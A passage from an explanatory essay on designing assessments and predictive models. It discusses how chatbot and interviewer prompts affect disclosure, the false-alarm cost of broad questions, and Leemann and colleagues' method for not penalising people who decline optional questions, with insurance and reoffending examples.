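A medical chatbot could also ask for details that people often omit, such as when a headache began and whether lying down makes it worse. It could show an example of a useful description before the patient starts typing. These prompts might make the short symptom reports that Reis and colleagues found more complete, especially if people don't realise the details matter. Their experiment didn't test such prompts, so it can't show how much of the missing information patients would add.

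Better evidence comes from real job applicants. Studies of AI interviewers by Jabarian and Henkel and by Aka and colleagues suggest that thorough questioning can draw out details and expose exaggeration. But extra questions lengthen an assessment, which may lead more applicants to drop out.

Broader wording can identify more people who are ill, but also produce more false alarms. The virtual interviewer that asked soldiers about "any bad dreams" may have recorded ordinary nightmares as symptoms. The invented figures below, for 1,000 patients of whom 100 are ill, show the trade-off.

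| Question | Ill patients who say "yes" | Well patients who say "yes" | Share of "yes" answers from ill patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Broad | 70 | 160 | 30% |

The broad question raises the detection rate from 40% to 70%, but the clinic has to follow up 230 people instead of 60. The extra follow-ups may be worthwhile if each is a short conversation. If each is an investigation, the broad question could frighten people into saying less.

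Examples can also influence the answers. A patient who wants a quick appointment may copy the symptoms in a sample description, and one who fears hospital may deny them. Better questions therefore help most when people are willing to answer but don't know what the assessor needs.

### Questions people can decline

Some assessments let people decline to answer, but a model may still draw conclusions from the missing answer. Leemann and colleagues use the example of an insurer that offers customers an optional fitness app. People who already wear fitness trackers tend to exercise more, so the model can learn that customers who decline the app are less fit, and it then uses information those customers chose not to give.

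The researchers propose that people who decline to share their data receive the average prediction for everyone with the same basic details, including those who did share. They illustrate this with three customers on the same plan in the same Australian state. The "ordinary" column shows what a model would predict if it fitted these three records exactly.

| Fitness score | Actual treatment costs | Ordinary prediction | Protected prediction |
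|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 92% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Declined | $64,000 | $64,000 | $24,000 |

The $24,000 is the average cost for all three customers. To train a model that makes this prediction, the researchers copy each record that includes a fitness score, delete the score from the copy and train on both versions. The records without a score then represent everyone, so the model can't learn anything from a score being missing.

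Protection stops the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described, because the assessor no longer treats silence as bad news. But the protected predictions in this example add up to $32,000, while the customers' treatment costs $72,000. An insurer that set its prices this way would have to raise the other $40,000 another way, such as by charging everyone more.

Leemann and colleagues tested the method on existing data sets. In one used to predict reoffending, the optional feature was the number of previous offences. Among people whose number was missing, 51% got a favourable prediction from a model that never used this feature, 33% from an ordinary model that did, and 51% from the protected model.

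The next table shows error rates when simulated people shared the optional information only if it helped them.

| Prediction | Optional feature | Model without the feature | Protected model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Glucose level | 29.3% | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Reoffending | Previous offences | 42.9% | 40.9% | 36.7% |
| Income above $50,000 | Education | 16.1% | 15.9% | 14.9% |

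The protected model used what people shared, so its error rate was up to 2.7 percentage points lower than that of a model without the feature. It was 1 to 4 points less accurate than an ordinary model because it did not penalise people who declined to share.

No real person chose whether to answer in these tests. In six of the eight real data sets, the researchers removed values themselves. The other two already had gaps, but they covered sick horses and a water treatment plant. The tests therefore can't show whether protection would lead people to trust an assessor more or share more with it.

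The basic method may even give people less reason to share. A customer with a poor fitness score could still pay more for revealing it, but would no longer pay extra for withholding it. Leemann and colleagues suggest having the system ignore optional information whenever it would raise the premium. Sharing could then only help customers, as with the truthful classifiers described earlier, but they would have to believe this for it to encourage them to share.

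Giving people who leave a question blank the average score for people with similar basic details suits insurance discounts better than mental health triage. A patient who skipped the question about suicidal thoughts would get an average risk score, even if most patients who skipped it were in danger.
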